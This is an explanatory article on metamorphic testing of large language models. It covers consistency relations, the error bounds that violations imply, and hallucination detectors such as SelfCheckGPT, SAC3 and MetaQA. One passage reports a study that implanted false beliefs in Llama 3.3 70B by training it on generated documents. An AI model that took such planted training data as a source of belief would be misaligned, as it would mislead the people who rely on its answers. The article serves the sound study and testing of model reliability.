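# Metamorphic testing of large language models for hallucination, reasoning and code generation

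## What metamorphic testing is

Metamorphic testing is a method of checking software when nobody knows what the correct output is. A tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way whose effect on the correct output is predictable, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions, work through problems and write code. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently. If a model names one capital for Australia and a different one when the user rewords the question, a tester who doesn't know the capital can still tell that at least one answer is wrong.

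### The oracle problem

Every software test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which is called a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be a formal specification, a list of expected values, or a person who judges the output. The oracle problem occurs when no oracle exists or when the one available takes too much effort to use.

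Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two junctions on a large road map. Checking that its answer is a real route is quick, but confirming that no shorter one exists could mean listing every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions. This is the main example in *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review published twenty years after the report of the same name. Barr and colleagues argue that software researchers have done much better at producing test inputs than at judging outputs, and that people have to judge the outputs when no automatic oracle exists. They class metamorphic testing as a partial oracle, meaning that it can judge some cases but not others.

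### Relations in place of answers

Chen and colleagues originally proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to make new tests out of the ones a program had passed. Testers had been setting those tests aside and paying attention to the ones that exposed an error, although a faulty program can return a correct output by luck. One of their examples is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, their faulty program correctly reports position 6, even though it skips an element whenever it moves to the upper half. The tester then makes new tests by searching for the neighbours of 25. The program should find 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but it finds neither.

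Another of their examples is a program that solves simultaneous linear equations. It returns the right solution for one set of three equations, and substituting that solution back into the equations reveals no error. The order of the equations cannot affect their solution, but when the tester swaps the second and third, the program reports that no solution exists.

The example that most introductions use came from neither of these. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) calls the sine function the "prototypical example". Few people could say whether a program that returns 0.94382 for sin(1.234) has the last digit right, but they can test the program without knowing. For every number x, sin(π − x) = sin(x), so the program must return the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.9076). If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has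 a fault.

The sine equation is a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the general form, in which an output relation must hold whenever the corresponding input relation holds. For the sine, the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is sin(x₂) = sin(x₁).

That form covers most of the relations in use, but the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues defines a metamorphic relation more widely, as any necessary property of the correct function f that involves two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The sine always lies between −1 and 1, for example, but this is not a metamorphic relation because it involves only one input. The wider definition includes relations that do not split neatly into an input part and an output part. If the shortest route from a to b passes through c, then the shortest distances from a to c and from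 c to b must add up to the shortest distance from a to b, and the tester needs the first output to choose those follow-up inputs. The relation also does not have to be an equality. In an example from Segura and colleagues, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides metamorphic testing into four steps and illustrates them with a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

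1. The tester picks a source input, from an existing collection or at random: "The movie is good."
2. The tester transforms it into a follow-up input, as the relation prescribes. Here the relation is that a synonym should not change the label, and the follow-up input is "The movie is excellent."
3. The model runs on both inputs.
4. The tester, or more often a script, compares the outputs. Different labels break the relation. This is a violation, and the test raises an alarm.

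The choice of words in this example matters because "excellent" is more positive than "good". That difference shouldn't change the result when a model chooses among three labels, but a model that scores reviews out of ten could rightly give the two sentences different scores.

Metamorphic testing takes little manual work because one relation applies to any number of inputs. Terragni calls writing the relation a one-time effort, after which a computer can generate and check millions of pairs without labelled answers. How much the tests find depends heavily on which relations the tester picks. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on six conventional programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. Those programs compute well-defined functions, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for systems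 that write prose.

### From conventional software to language models

The idea took hold in language processing with CheckList, a testing method and toolkit that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which won the award for best overall paper at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Two of CheckList's three kinds of test come from metamorphic testing. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, and a directional test changes it in a way that should push the prediction in a known direction. Neither needs labelled data, so the team could run them on unlabelled tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed the predicted sentiment in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft's commercial service, 20.8% for Google's and 14.8% for Amazon's. These 2019 classifiers chose among a few labels. After the release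 of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers turned to models that write free text, and the number of publications climbed steeply after 2024. In May 2026 Zheng and colleagues counted 93 studies up to the end of April. Of these, 70 apply metamorphic testing to language models and 34 use language models to carry out metamorphic testing, for instance by having them propose relations or write follow-up inputs (11 studies do both). By comparison, Segura and colleagues had found 119 papers on metamorphic testing of every kind of software from 1998 to 2015.

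Metamorphic testing suits language models because the oracle problem is severe for them. Developers who trained a classifier from scratch used to collect thousands of labelled examples and could hold some back for testing, but those who build on a ready-made language model only write a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. Terragni concludes that without labelled data for training, there is usually none for testing either, and that public benchmarks rarely match the inputs a particular product receives. Even with money for labelling, the right label is often unclear. A document can be summarised well in many ways, and two human judges may disagree about which summaries are good. It is easier to require that two summaries of the same document agree on who did what.

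Still, "a paraphrase gets the same answer" is closer to a rule of thumb than to a theorem like sin(π − x) = sin(x). This is partly because a language model usually draws each next piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Zheng and colleagues point out that some variation can remain even under settings meant to remove it, because of hardware and implementation details. A violation may therefore reflect ordinary variation rather than the rewording. They recommend running each pair repeatedly and comparing the distributions of outputs, although many existing studies rely on one run or a handful.

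Comparing outputs is also harder for free text than for the sine, where the script subtracts one number from another. The script has to treat "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra, in the ACT" as the same answer, so it needs a second program, often another language model, to judge whether two texts agree in meaning. That program also makes mistakes. Terragni, whose group used an automatic similarity score for this, concedes that the score effectively becomes part of the oracle.

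Language is ambiguous, so a paraphrase can unintentionally change a question's meaning and make a different answer correct. A tester can guard against this by allowing only the safest rewordings, but Zheng and colleagues see a tradeoff between relations that are too weak, which miss important failures, and relations that are too strict, which raise false alarms.

### Three families of relation

For factual answers, reasoning and code, most of the relations fall into three families.

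The simplest metamorphic relation is that inputs with the same meaning must get the same answer. For example, a model must give the same answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" Similar relations cover changes that alter the text's meaning but shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming the child in an arithmetic problem.

A model's answers to logically linked questions must be consistent with each other. If it answers yes to "Is a tiger heavier than a beetle?", it must answer no to "Is a beetle heavier than a tiger?" The two questions have different meanings and different correct answers, but the answer to one determines the answer to the other. Negation, symmetry and chains of implication all provide such relations. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a chain of implication on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. If question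 A duplicates both B and C, then B must duplicate C.

For code, the principle is "same program behaviour, so same output". Renaming a variable from "total" to "t" throughout a function is a semantics-preserving transformation, meaning that it doesn't change what the function does. A model that predicts what the function returns for the input 5 must therefore predict the same value before and after the renaming. The principle also applies to code that a model writes. Two differently worded requests for a sorting function may produce programs that look very different, but both must return the same result for the same list. The tester can run the programs and compare their results, so Terragni expects fewer false alarms from code than from prose.

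This last family has the best record outside language models. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes how another team tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The team took a program and an input, deleted the statements that never ran on that input, and compiled both versions, which had to behave identically on the same input. The check exposed more than 100 faults in two of the most widely used C compilers. An earlier attempt with different relations had found two faults.

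### Counting a check's mistakes

An imperfect oracle can err in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls them the miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, and the false alarm, where the tester believes that a correct one has failed. To count these errors, researchers run a check on questions that have reference answers, without giving it those answers, and then use them to grade its verdicts. The table shows invented results for a model that answered 200 of 1,000 questions wrongly.

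| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags (120 of 200, or 60%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (120 of 160, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that the check flags (40 of 800, or 5%). Many studies also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (about 0.67 here).

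Precision depends on both the check and how often the model errs. Suppose a better model gets only 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong, while recall stays at 60% and the false positive rate at 5%. The check flags 12 wrong answers and 49 correct ones, so precision drops from 75% to about 20%. Precision measured on a weak model with hard questions is therefore a poor guide to precision on a strong model with easy ones, even if the check works equally well on both.

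Not all authors use these names the same way. Terragni reports a "true positive rate" of around 62% from a manual review of 937 violations. In most statistical writing that phrase means recall, but this figure is the share of alarms that turned out to be real, which is precision. Recall can't be calculated from a review of alarms alone, because that leaves out the wrong answers that raised no alarm.

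## What a passed or failed check proves

Because a metamorphic relation is a necessary property of correct outputs, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this reasoning to systems whose answers people can't grade, including chess engines that play better than any human. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so Argentina's chance of surviving it must be at least 50%. If the model puts that chance at 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the tester can't tell which.

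### The least error that a violation rate implies

When a check fails, the error may be in the follow-up output rather than the original one. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase. "Neutral" was correct, because nothing in the text showed that the man was performing; he could have been playing at home. The relation was valid and the violation exposed a real error in the answer to the paraphrase, but it was a false alarm for a tester who only wanted to check the original answer.

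Over many pairs, violations do give a minimum error rate. Suppose a tester asks a set of questions in two wordings, each question has one right answer, and the rewording never changes it. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of wrong answers to the first and second wording, and v the share of pairs that disagree. Every disagreeing pair contains at least one wrong answer, so v ≤ e₁ + e₂. Dividing by two gives

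(e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ v/2.

If 20% of the pairs disagree, the average error rate over the two wordings is at least 10%. The exact rate is v/2 + d/2 + s, where v is the share of pairs that disagree, d is the share with two different wrong answers, and s is the share with the same wrong answer twice. For yes/no questions, d is zero because there is only one wrong answer. The tester cannot observe s, and it can be large.

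The errors behind the average can be very unevenly spread. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) gave several models 350 logic questions, each with four rewritten versions that they had checked by hand. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the originals correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the questions. It got 4 originals wrong and at least one version wrong for 139 questions, so for 135 questions the original answer was right and a rewritten one was wrong. A check that treated every disagreement as an error in the original answer would have raised 135 false alarms and caught at most four errors.

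Invalid relations lower the bound. If the rewording changes the correct answer in a share w of the pairs, the two answers in those pairs may differ without any error, and the guaranteed minimum falls to (v − w)/2. Terragni's group measured a precision of roughly 60% by hand. At that precision, disagreement in 20% of pairs would support a minimum of 6%.

With more than two wordings, a check can show that more than one answer is wrong. If a model answers "Sydney" to six wordings of the question about Australia's capital and "Canberra" to four, at least four answers are wrong, because at most one city can be right. The actual number of errors can be higher, because the majority answer isn't necessarily the true one. Here it is six, since the capital is Canberra.

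### What a pass leaves open

A model that gives the same wrong answer, "Sydney", to all ten wordings of a question still passes. Consistency is necessary for correctness, but a model can be consistent for other reasons, so a pass is not by itself evidence that its answers are true. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules without exceptions, so that every violation was a real fault, and deliberately accepted that they would find fewer faults.

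Repeated errors limit recall. Let c be the share of a model's errors that recur with the same meaning under every variant the check uses. The check misses these errors because their outputs match, so recall cannot exceed 1 − c unless the program that compares the answers mistakes matching ones for different ones. Without such mistakes, a check that catches a share r of the remaining errors has a recall of r(1 − c). A tester can raise the limit only by finding new variants under which the model stops repeating some of these errors.

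A hypothetical model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and 80 of those errors are stable. The check catches 90% of the 120 unstable errors and also flags 5% of the correct answers. A better model then replaces it and makes only 100 errors, 70 of them stable. The check still catches unstable errors and flags correct answers at the same rates.

| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
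| Stable errors | 80 | 70 |
| Unstable errors found | 108 of 120 | 27 of 30 |
| False alarms | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| Recall | 54% | 27% |
| Precision | 73% | 37.5% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 92 of 852 (10.8%) | 73 of 928 (7.9%) |

The better model makes half as many errors as the first, but the number that get past the check falls only from 92 to 73. A pass is also less informative for the better model. It lowers the chance that an answer is wrong only from 10% to 7.9%, compared with a drop from 20% to 10.8% for the first model.

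The better model makes fewer errors, and a larger share of them are stable. Had the share of stable errors stayed at 40%, the check would have found 54 of the model's 100 errors and raised 45 false alarms. Recall would have stayed at 54%, and precision would have dropped to about 55% because there were fewer errors to find. The larger share of stable errors accounts for the rest of the drop in precision and all of the drop in recall. A more accurate model can therefore be harder to check when the improvement removes mostly unstable errors. If it removed stable and unstable errors at the same rate, recall would stay the same.

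### Paraphrase, negation, implication and transitivity

Relations differ in which errors they can expose. The table covers a model that judges statements true or false. The third column shows how often a model that tossed a coin for every answer would pass, and the last column gives the minimum average error when a share v of the tests fail. For transitivity the minimum is v/3, because each failed test involves three answers and a single wrong one can be enough to cause the failure.

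| Relation and example | Answers that break it | Coin-toss passes | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Sydney is Australia's capital"; "Australia's capital is Sydney" | Different answers | 1/2 | v/2 |
| Negation: "Sydney is Australia's capital"; "Sydney is not Australia's capital" | The same answer twice | 1/2 | v/2 |
| Implication: "Sydney is Australia's capital"; "Australia's capital is on the coast" | True, then false | 3/4 | v/2 |
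| Transitivity: "Mars is larger than Venus"; "Venus is larger than Mercury"; "Mars is larger than Mercury" | True, true, false; or false, false, true | 3/4 | v/3 |

Paraphrase tests can't detect a habit of agreeing, because a model that answers "true" to everything passes them all. Such a model fails every negation test. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both to whether an albatross is an organism and to whether an albatross is not an organism. But if "cannot be determined" is an allowed answer, a model that always gives it passes every negation test, since a statement that can't be determined has a negation that can't be determined either. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, it wrongly gave that answer to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some".

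Gu and Chen's results suggest that logical rewrites disrupt more answers than surface changes do. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the rewrite right in 98.7% of cases when the rewrite only put the question in the passive voice, 84.6% when it added a double negation, and 72.4% when it used the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The differences were much smaller, almost zero, for o4-mini, a model built for reasoning. These scores measure correctness as well as consistency, because Gu and Chen counted a pair as consistent only if both answers matched the reference answers. A model that repeated the same mistake twice would therefore score as inconsistent, even though it would pass a metamorphic test.

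Implication checks can catch errors that paraphrase and negation checks miss, but only if the model answers related questions correctly. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital but places the national parliament in Canberra, a question linking capitals to parliaments can expose the contradiction. If it also places the parliament in Sydney, there is no contradiction to expose. Each example in the table contains a falsehood, and a model that answered consistently with that falsehood and its consequences would pass all four tests. Transitivity checks on rankings have the same limit, since all 24 possible rankings of four planets by size are transitive but only one is correct.

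A classifier can pass a consistency check without detecting truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed to find out what a model knows by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The training rewarded the probe for giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, with one of them close to one. This was expected to rule out most features other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any feature that assigns 1 or 0 to each question can meet both conditions. For example, a rule h could assign 1 to questions with an even number of letters and 0 to the rest. If the probe outputs h for the "yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "no" version, the two numbers always add up to one and one of them is always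 zero, so the probe scores perfectly.

The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. The proof concerns a model's activations, but the same counting argument applies to its answers. A model can answer n yes/no questions in 2ⁿ ways. Every one of these passes the check if the model gives the opposite answer to each negated question, but only one is entirely true.

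Coherent false beliefs can also arise in real models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 generated documents per falsehood. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Implanted beliefs carried over to related tasks, which for the cake example included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most kinds of belief also survived four rounds of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Slocum and colleagues didn't run metamorphic tests, but a model that carries a falsehood this far into related tasks should pass many of them.

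### Why a model may reject its own answer

Training instilled the most implausible falsehoods less reliably. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it.

If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, a metamorphic relation can require it to say yes when asked whether Sydney is the capital. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) calls this property generator-validator consistency. Checking it can expose errors that paraphrasing the question misses, because answering and judging are different tasks. To name a capital, a model has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, but to judge a proposed capital it only has to choose between yes and no.

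In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether such facts were correct before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually. A model could then name the wrong cure and reject its own answer when asked to check it.

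Davidson and colleagues also found that after they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Asking such a model whether its answer is correct would not reveal this contradiction. The tester would have to think of asking about the old answer as well.

In some tests, models often reject their own answers. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that on three sets of questions built to provoke false explanations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), models wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and were then asked in a separate query whether it was one. The second response contradicted the first in roughly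 1% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and subject. For a similar test, Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the rejections give only a lower bound on misunderstanding. A rejection shows that either the answer or the verdict is wrong, but the test can't detect a wrong answer that the model approves.

There is a formal link between the two tasks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a base model, meaning one that has learned from text but has had no further training as an assistant. They turn it into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Then they test this judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half errors drawn uniformly at random. If V is the set of valid statements, they prove that

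error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated at that threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. With a small δ as well, a model that misjudges 20% of the test statements must therefore make errors in at least about 40% of what it generates.

The theorem supports the view that judging is easier, but it gives no reason to expect a model to catch its own stable errors. The test uses random errors, unlike the errors a model makes itself. The judge also accepts any statement to which the model assigns a high enough probability, including a falsehood the model produces repeatedly. *UQ* (2025), a study of how models handle unsolved questions, found that the gap between answering and judging widens as models improve, but the trend was noisy and the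 models were judging other models' answers.

### Disagreement between sampled programs

For code, the argument about disagreement becomes a theorem about a single error rate. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ask a model for two programs from the same description. They make three assumptions:

- For each task description there is one correct function f*, which fixes the right output for every input.
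- The two programs, Π₁ and Π₂, are independent draws from the same model and description.
- The input X comes from a distribution that represents how people would use the program.

They define the error E as the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output, P(Π₁(X) ≠ f*(X)), and the incoherence I as the probability that the two programs disagree, P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X)). The result is that, for every task and every input distribution,

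I ≤ 2E.

The proof uses the same step as the proof of the v/2 bound. If the programs disagree on an input, at least one of them differs from f*, so the probability of disagreement is at most the sum of their two error probabilities. Here both probabilities equal E, because both programs come from the same source. The error is therefore at least I/2 for the model's output on that description, not just for an average over two wordings. Valentin and colleagues prove the same inequality for a stricter definition, under which two programs differ if they disagree on any input. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so in practice a tester has to sample inputs.

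The theorem also means that a check based on incoherence never flags a task on which the model makes no errors. It may still flag a task where the user received a correct program but a different sample was wrong. The guarantee fails if the description allows several behaviours. For example, a request to sort names that doesn't mention capital letters can produce two acceptable programs whose outputs disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) notes that some recent methods therefore treat disagreement as a sign that the request was incomplete.

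Agreement supports a much weaker conclusion. Valentin and colleagues give a formula for the number of trials a tester needs, each with a new pair of programs and a new input. After 299 trials without a disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that incoherence, the rate at which two programs disagree, is at most 1%. This doesn't limit how often the programs are wrong, because they can agree on a wrong output. To save money, the team reused the same ten programs for each task, so their tests covered only those ten and not everything the model might write.

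Two models can have the same rate of disagreement among their programs but very different error rates. Suppose that on some input a model's programs are wrong with probability e, and all the wrong ones return the same value. Two programs then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% whether e is 10% or 90%. From 18% disagreement, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 9%, which is nearly exact when e is 10% but far too low when e is 90%.

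Programs can agree and all be wrong, which weakens agreement as evidence of correctness. *UCoder* (2025), a method for training code models without reference answers, assumes that correct programs behave identically and incorrect ones fail in different ways. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives a counterexample in which three programs from the model Qwen3-8B looked different but all left the last element out of a count, so they agreed perfectly and were all wrong. More accurate models can have this problem too. In experiments by Valentin and colleagues, the two Claude 4 models had some of the lowest error rates but also some of the lowest detection rates. The ensemble study found that different models often don't share such mistakes, so it compared three programs from Qwen3-8B with three from another model, GLM4-9B. Disagreement between the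 two models could then expose an error that one of them repeats every time.

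## Factual answers: detection rates measured against known answers

How many errors a consistency check catches depends on how often models repeat their errors, which only experiments can show. For factual questions, researchers have measured detection rates by grading detectors against reference answers withheld from the detectors.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reason that the answers should agree when the model has learned the fact and vary when it has not. A model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will almost always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". For "John Smith is a", no continuation is much more likely than the others, so Smith may be a lawyer in one answer and a painter in the next. In metamorphic terms, the follow-up input is identical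 to the source input, and the relation requires both outputs to state the same facts.

The model first writes its answer at temperature 0, then answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model produces the most likely text. In the most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT, a language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples and decides whether the sample supports it. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so a sentence giving a date of birth scores 0.75 if 15 samples don't support it and the other 5 do.

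Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then checked the accuracy of all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% were partly wrong and 40% were entirely invented.

A tester turns such scores into alarms by choosing a threshold. A low threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To avoid depending on one choice, Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random scores would get 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%. The best result using the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own words was 87.5%, and users of commercial models often can't see those probabilities.

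The margin over guessing is more informative than the 93.4%. In a harder test, Manakul and colleagues left out the passages that were entirely invented and looked only for completely false sentences in the rest. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2% there, against 29.7% for random scores. When they replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3%. The same comparison could therefore have detected much of what the check missed if it had used a reliable text.

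SelfCheckGPT also requires a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one takes 20 extra passages and about 160 comparisons. Using four extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. When a small classifier trained to spot contradictions made the comparisons instead of the language model, the main result fell by less than one point, to 92.5%.

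This method suits biographies written by GPT-3, because a model that has to invent a little-known person's career can invent it differently each time. It works poorly for popular misconceptions, which a model may have read thousands of times and may repeat as consistently as facts.

### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of two ways that checking an answer by repeating the question can fail. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?", so the check would miss the error. Its first answer to a question about US senators was correct, but several of the repeated answers were wrong, so the check would raise a false alarm.

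Rewording a question can expose an error that repeating it doesn't. GPT-3.5 answered that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. It answered no again each time Zhang and colleagues repeated the question, although one reply changed the factors to 7 and 19. When they asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and 3691, the model correctly answered yes.

SAC3 automates this. A language model writes ten rewordings of a question, and a further query is used to discard any that don't mean the same as the original. The model under test answers the rest. SAC3 then compares whole question-and-answer pairs, because rewording a question can change its correct answer from yes to no. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" makes the same claim as "yes" to "Does 3691 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?"

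A second model, the verifier, can answer the same questions. The combined score is

S = S_Q + λ(S_M + S_QM).

S_Q is the share of rewordings for which the first model's answer conflicts with its original answer. S_M measures how often the verifier's answers to the original question conflict with that same original answer, and S_QM measures how often its answers to the rewordings do. The weight λ reflects how much the tester trusts the verifier and defaults to 1.

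The table gives results for GPT-3.5, with Guanaco, a 33-billion-parameter open model, as the verifier. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

| Test set | Same question repeated | Reworded questions | Rewordings and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
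| Prime numbers (500 questions) | 65.9% | 99.4% | – |
| US senators (500) | 56.1% | 99.7% | – |
| HotpotQA (250) | 74.2% | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| Natural Questions (250) | 70.5% | 77.2% | 77.2% |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows are weak evidence that the check works. Every number in the first set was prime, and every wrong answer was a "no" that the researchers had supplied. A model that said yes to every rewording without doing any arithmetic would contradict every wrong answer and agree with every correct one, so the check would score 100%. The senator questions have the same flaw, except that the correct answer is always no.

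The other two sets are a better test because they contain open questions with many possible answers, GPT-3.5 made the errors itself, and Zhang and colleagues marked its answers by hand. On both sets, rewording scored about seven points higher than repetition. The gains were similar when GPT-4 was tested, from 79.7 to 87.2 on HotpotQA and from 76.3 to 82.9 on Natural Questions.

The benefit of a verifier depends on which questions it can answer correctly. Adding Guanaco as a verifier gained almost six points on HotpotQA and nothing on Natural Questions. On a version of the senator test that contained only wrong answers, rewording alone caught 97.0% of them, but adding Guanaco lowered this to 85.6%. The rate fell because Guanaco declined to answer many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't contradict a false claim.

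Using a verifier also triples the number of answers the check needs, not counting the queries used to write rewordings and compare pairs. Zhang and colleagues found little further gain beyond five rewordings and suggest using two to four.

### Restating and negating the answer

A tester can also reword the answer instead of the question. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) does this with MetaQA, a method that uses only the model under test.

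1. The model answers the question in a short, complete sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. The same model writes several sentences with the same meaning, which Yang and colleagues call synonym mutations, and several with the opposite meaning, which they call antonym mutations. One of each might be "The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball" and "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball."
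3. The model judges each mutation in a separate query, so that its earlier verdicts can't influence the next one. It may reply "yes" (the sentence is true), "no" or "not sure".
4. Each verdict gets a score. For a synonym mutation, yes counts as 0 and no as 1. For an antonym mutation, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. "Not sure" always counts as 0.5.
5. The average of these scores is the hallucination score. MetaQA raises an alarm if it is at least 0.5.

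Suppose the model writes five mutations of each kind. It accepts four of the synonym mutations and rejects one, which adds 1 to the total. It rejects three of the antonym mutations, accepts one and is unsure about one, which adds 1.5. The score is 2.5/10, or 0.25, which does not raise an alarm.

This is a metamorphic relation in the wider sense, because the tester needs the first output to build the follow-up inputs. It is also a form of generator-validator consistency. The model produces an answer in the first step and only judges sentences in the third, so MetaQA can use cases where a model rejects its own claims.

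In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model was asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses and repeated the familiar myth that it is about 10%. The correct answer is virtually all of it. SelfCheckGPT's samples mostly repeated the 10% figure, so its score was 0.2. MetaQA's score was 0.75 because the model judged restatements of the same claim to be false. Both methods flag the answer at a threshold of 0.2, only MetaQA does at 0.5, and neither does at 0.8.

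### How many errors MetaQA caught

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,582 questions. They took 817 from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 610 from HotpotQA, where many questions require combining or comparing facts. The other 155 came from FreshQA, which tests knowledge of current events and includes questions with false premises. They used only those dated before 2023, so that the models could have learned the answers in training.

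Before measuring detection rates, Yang and colleagues added or updated correct answers for 238 TruthfulQA questions. One question asks for cities with more rainfall than Seattle, and the original list left out several valid cities, including Chicago. A correct answer missing from the list counts as a hallucination, and a detector that rightly accepts it is scored as having missed one. A language model first compared the models' answers with the references. Two of the researchers then checked the doubtful cases separately and disagreed on 0.5% of them.

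The table shows precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.306 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.654 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.584 | 0.376 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.521 | 0.147 |

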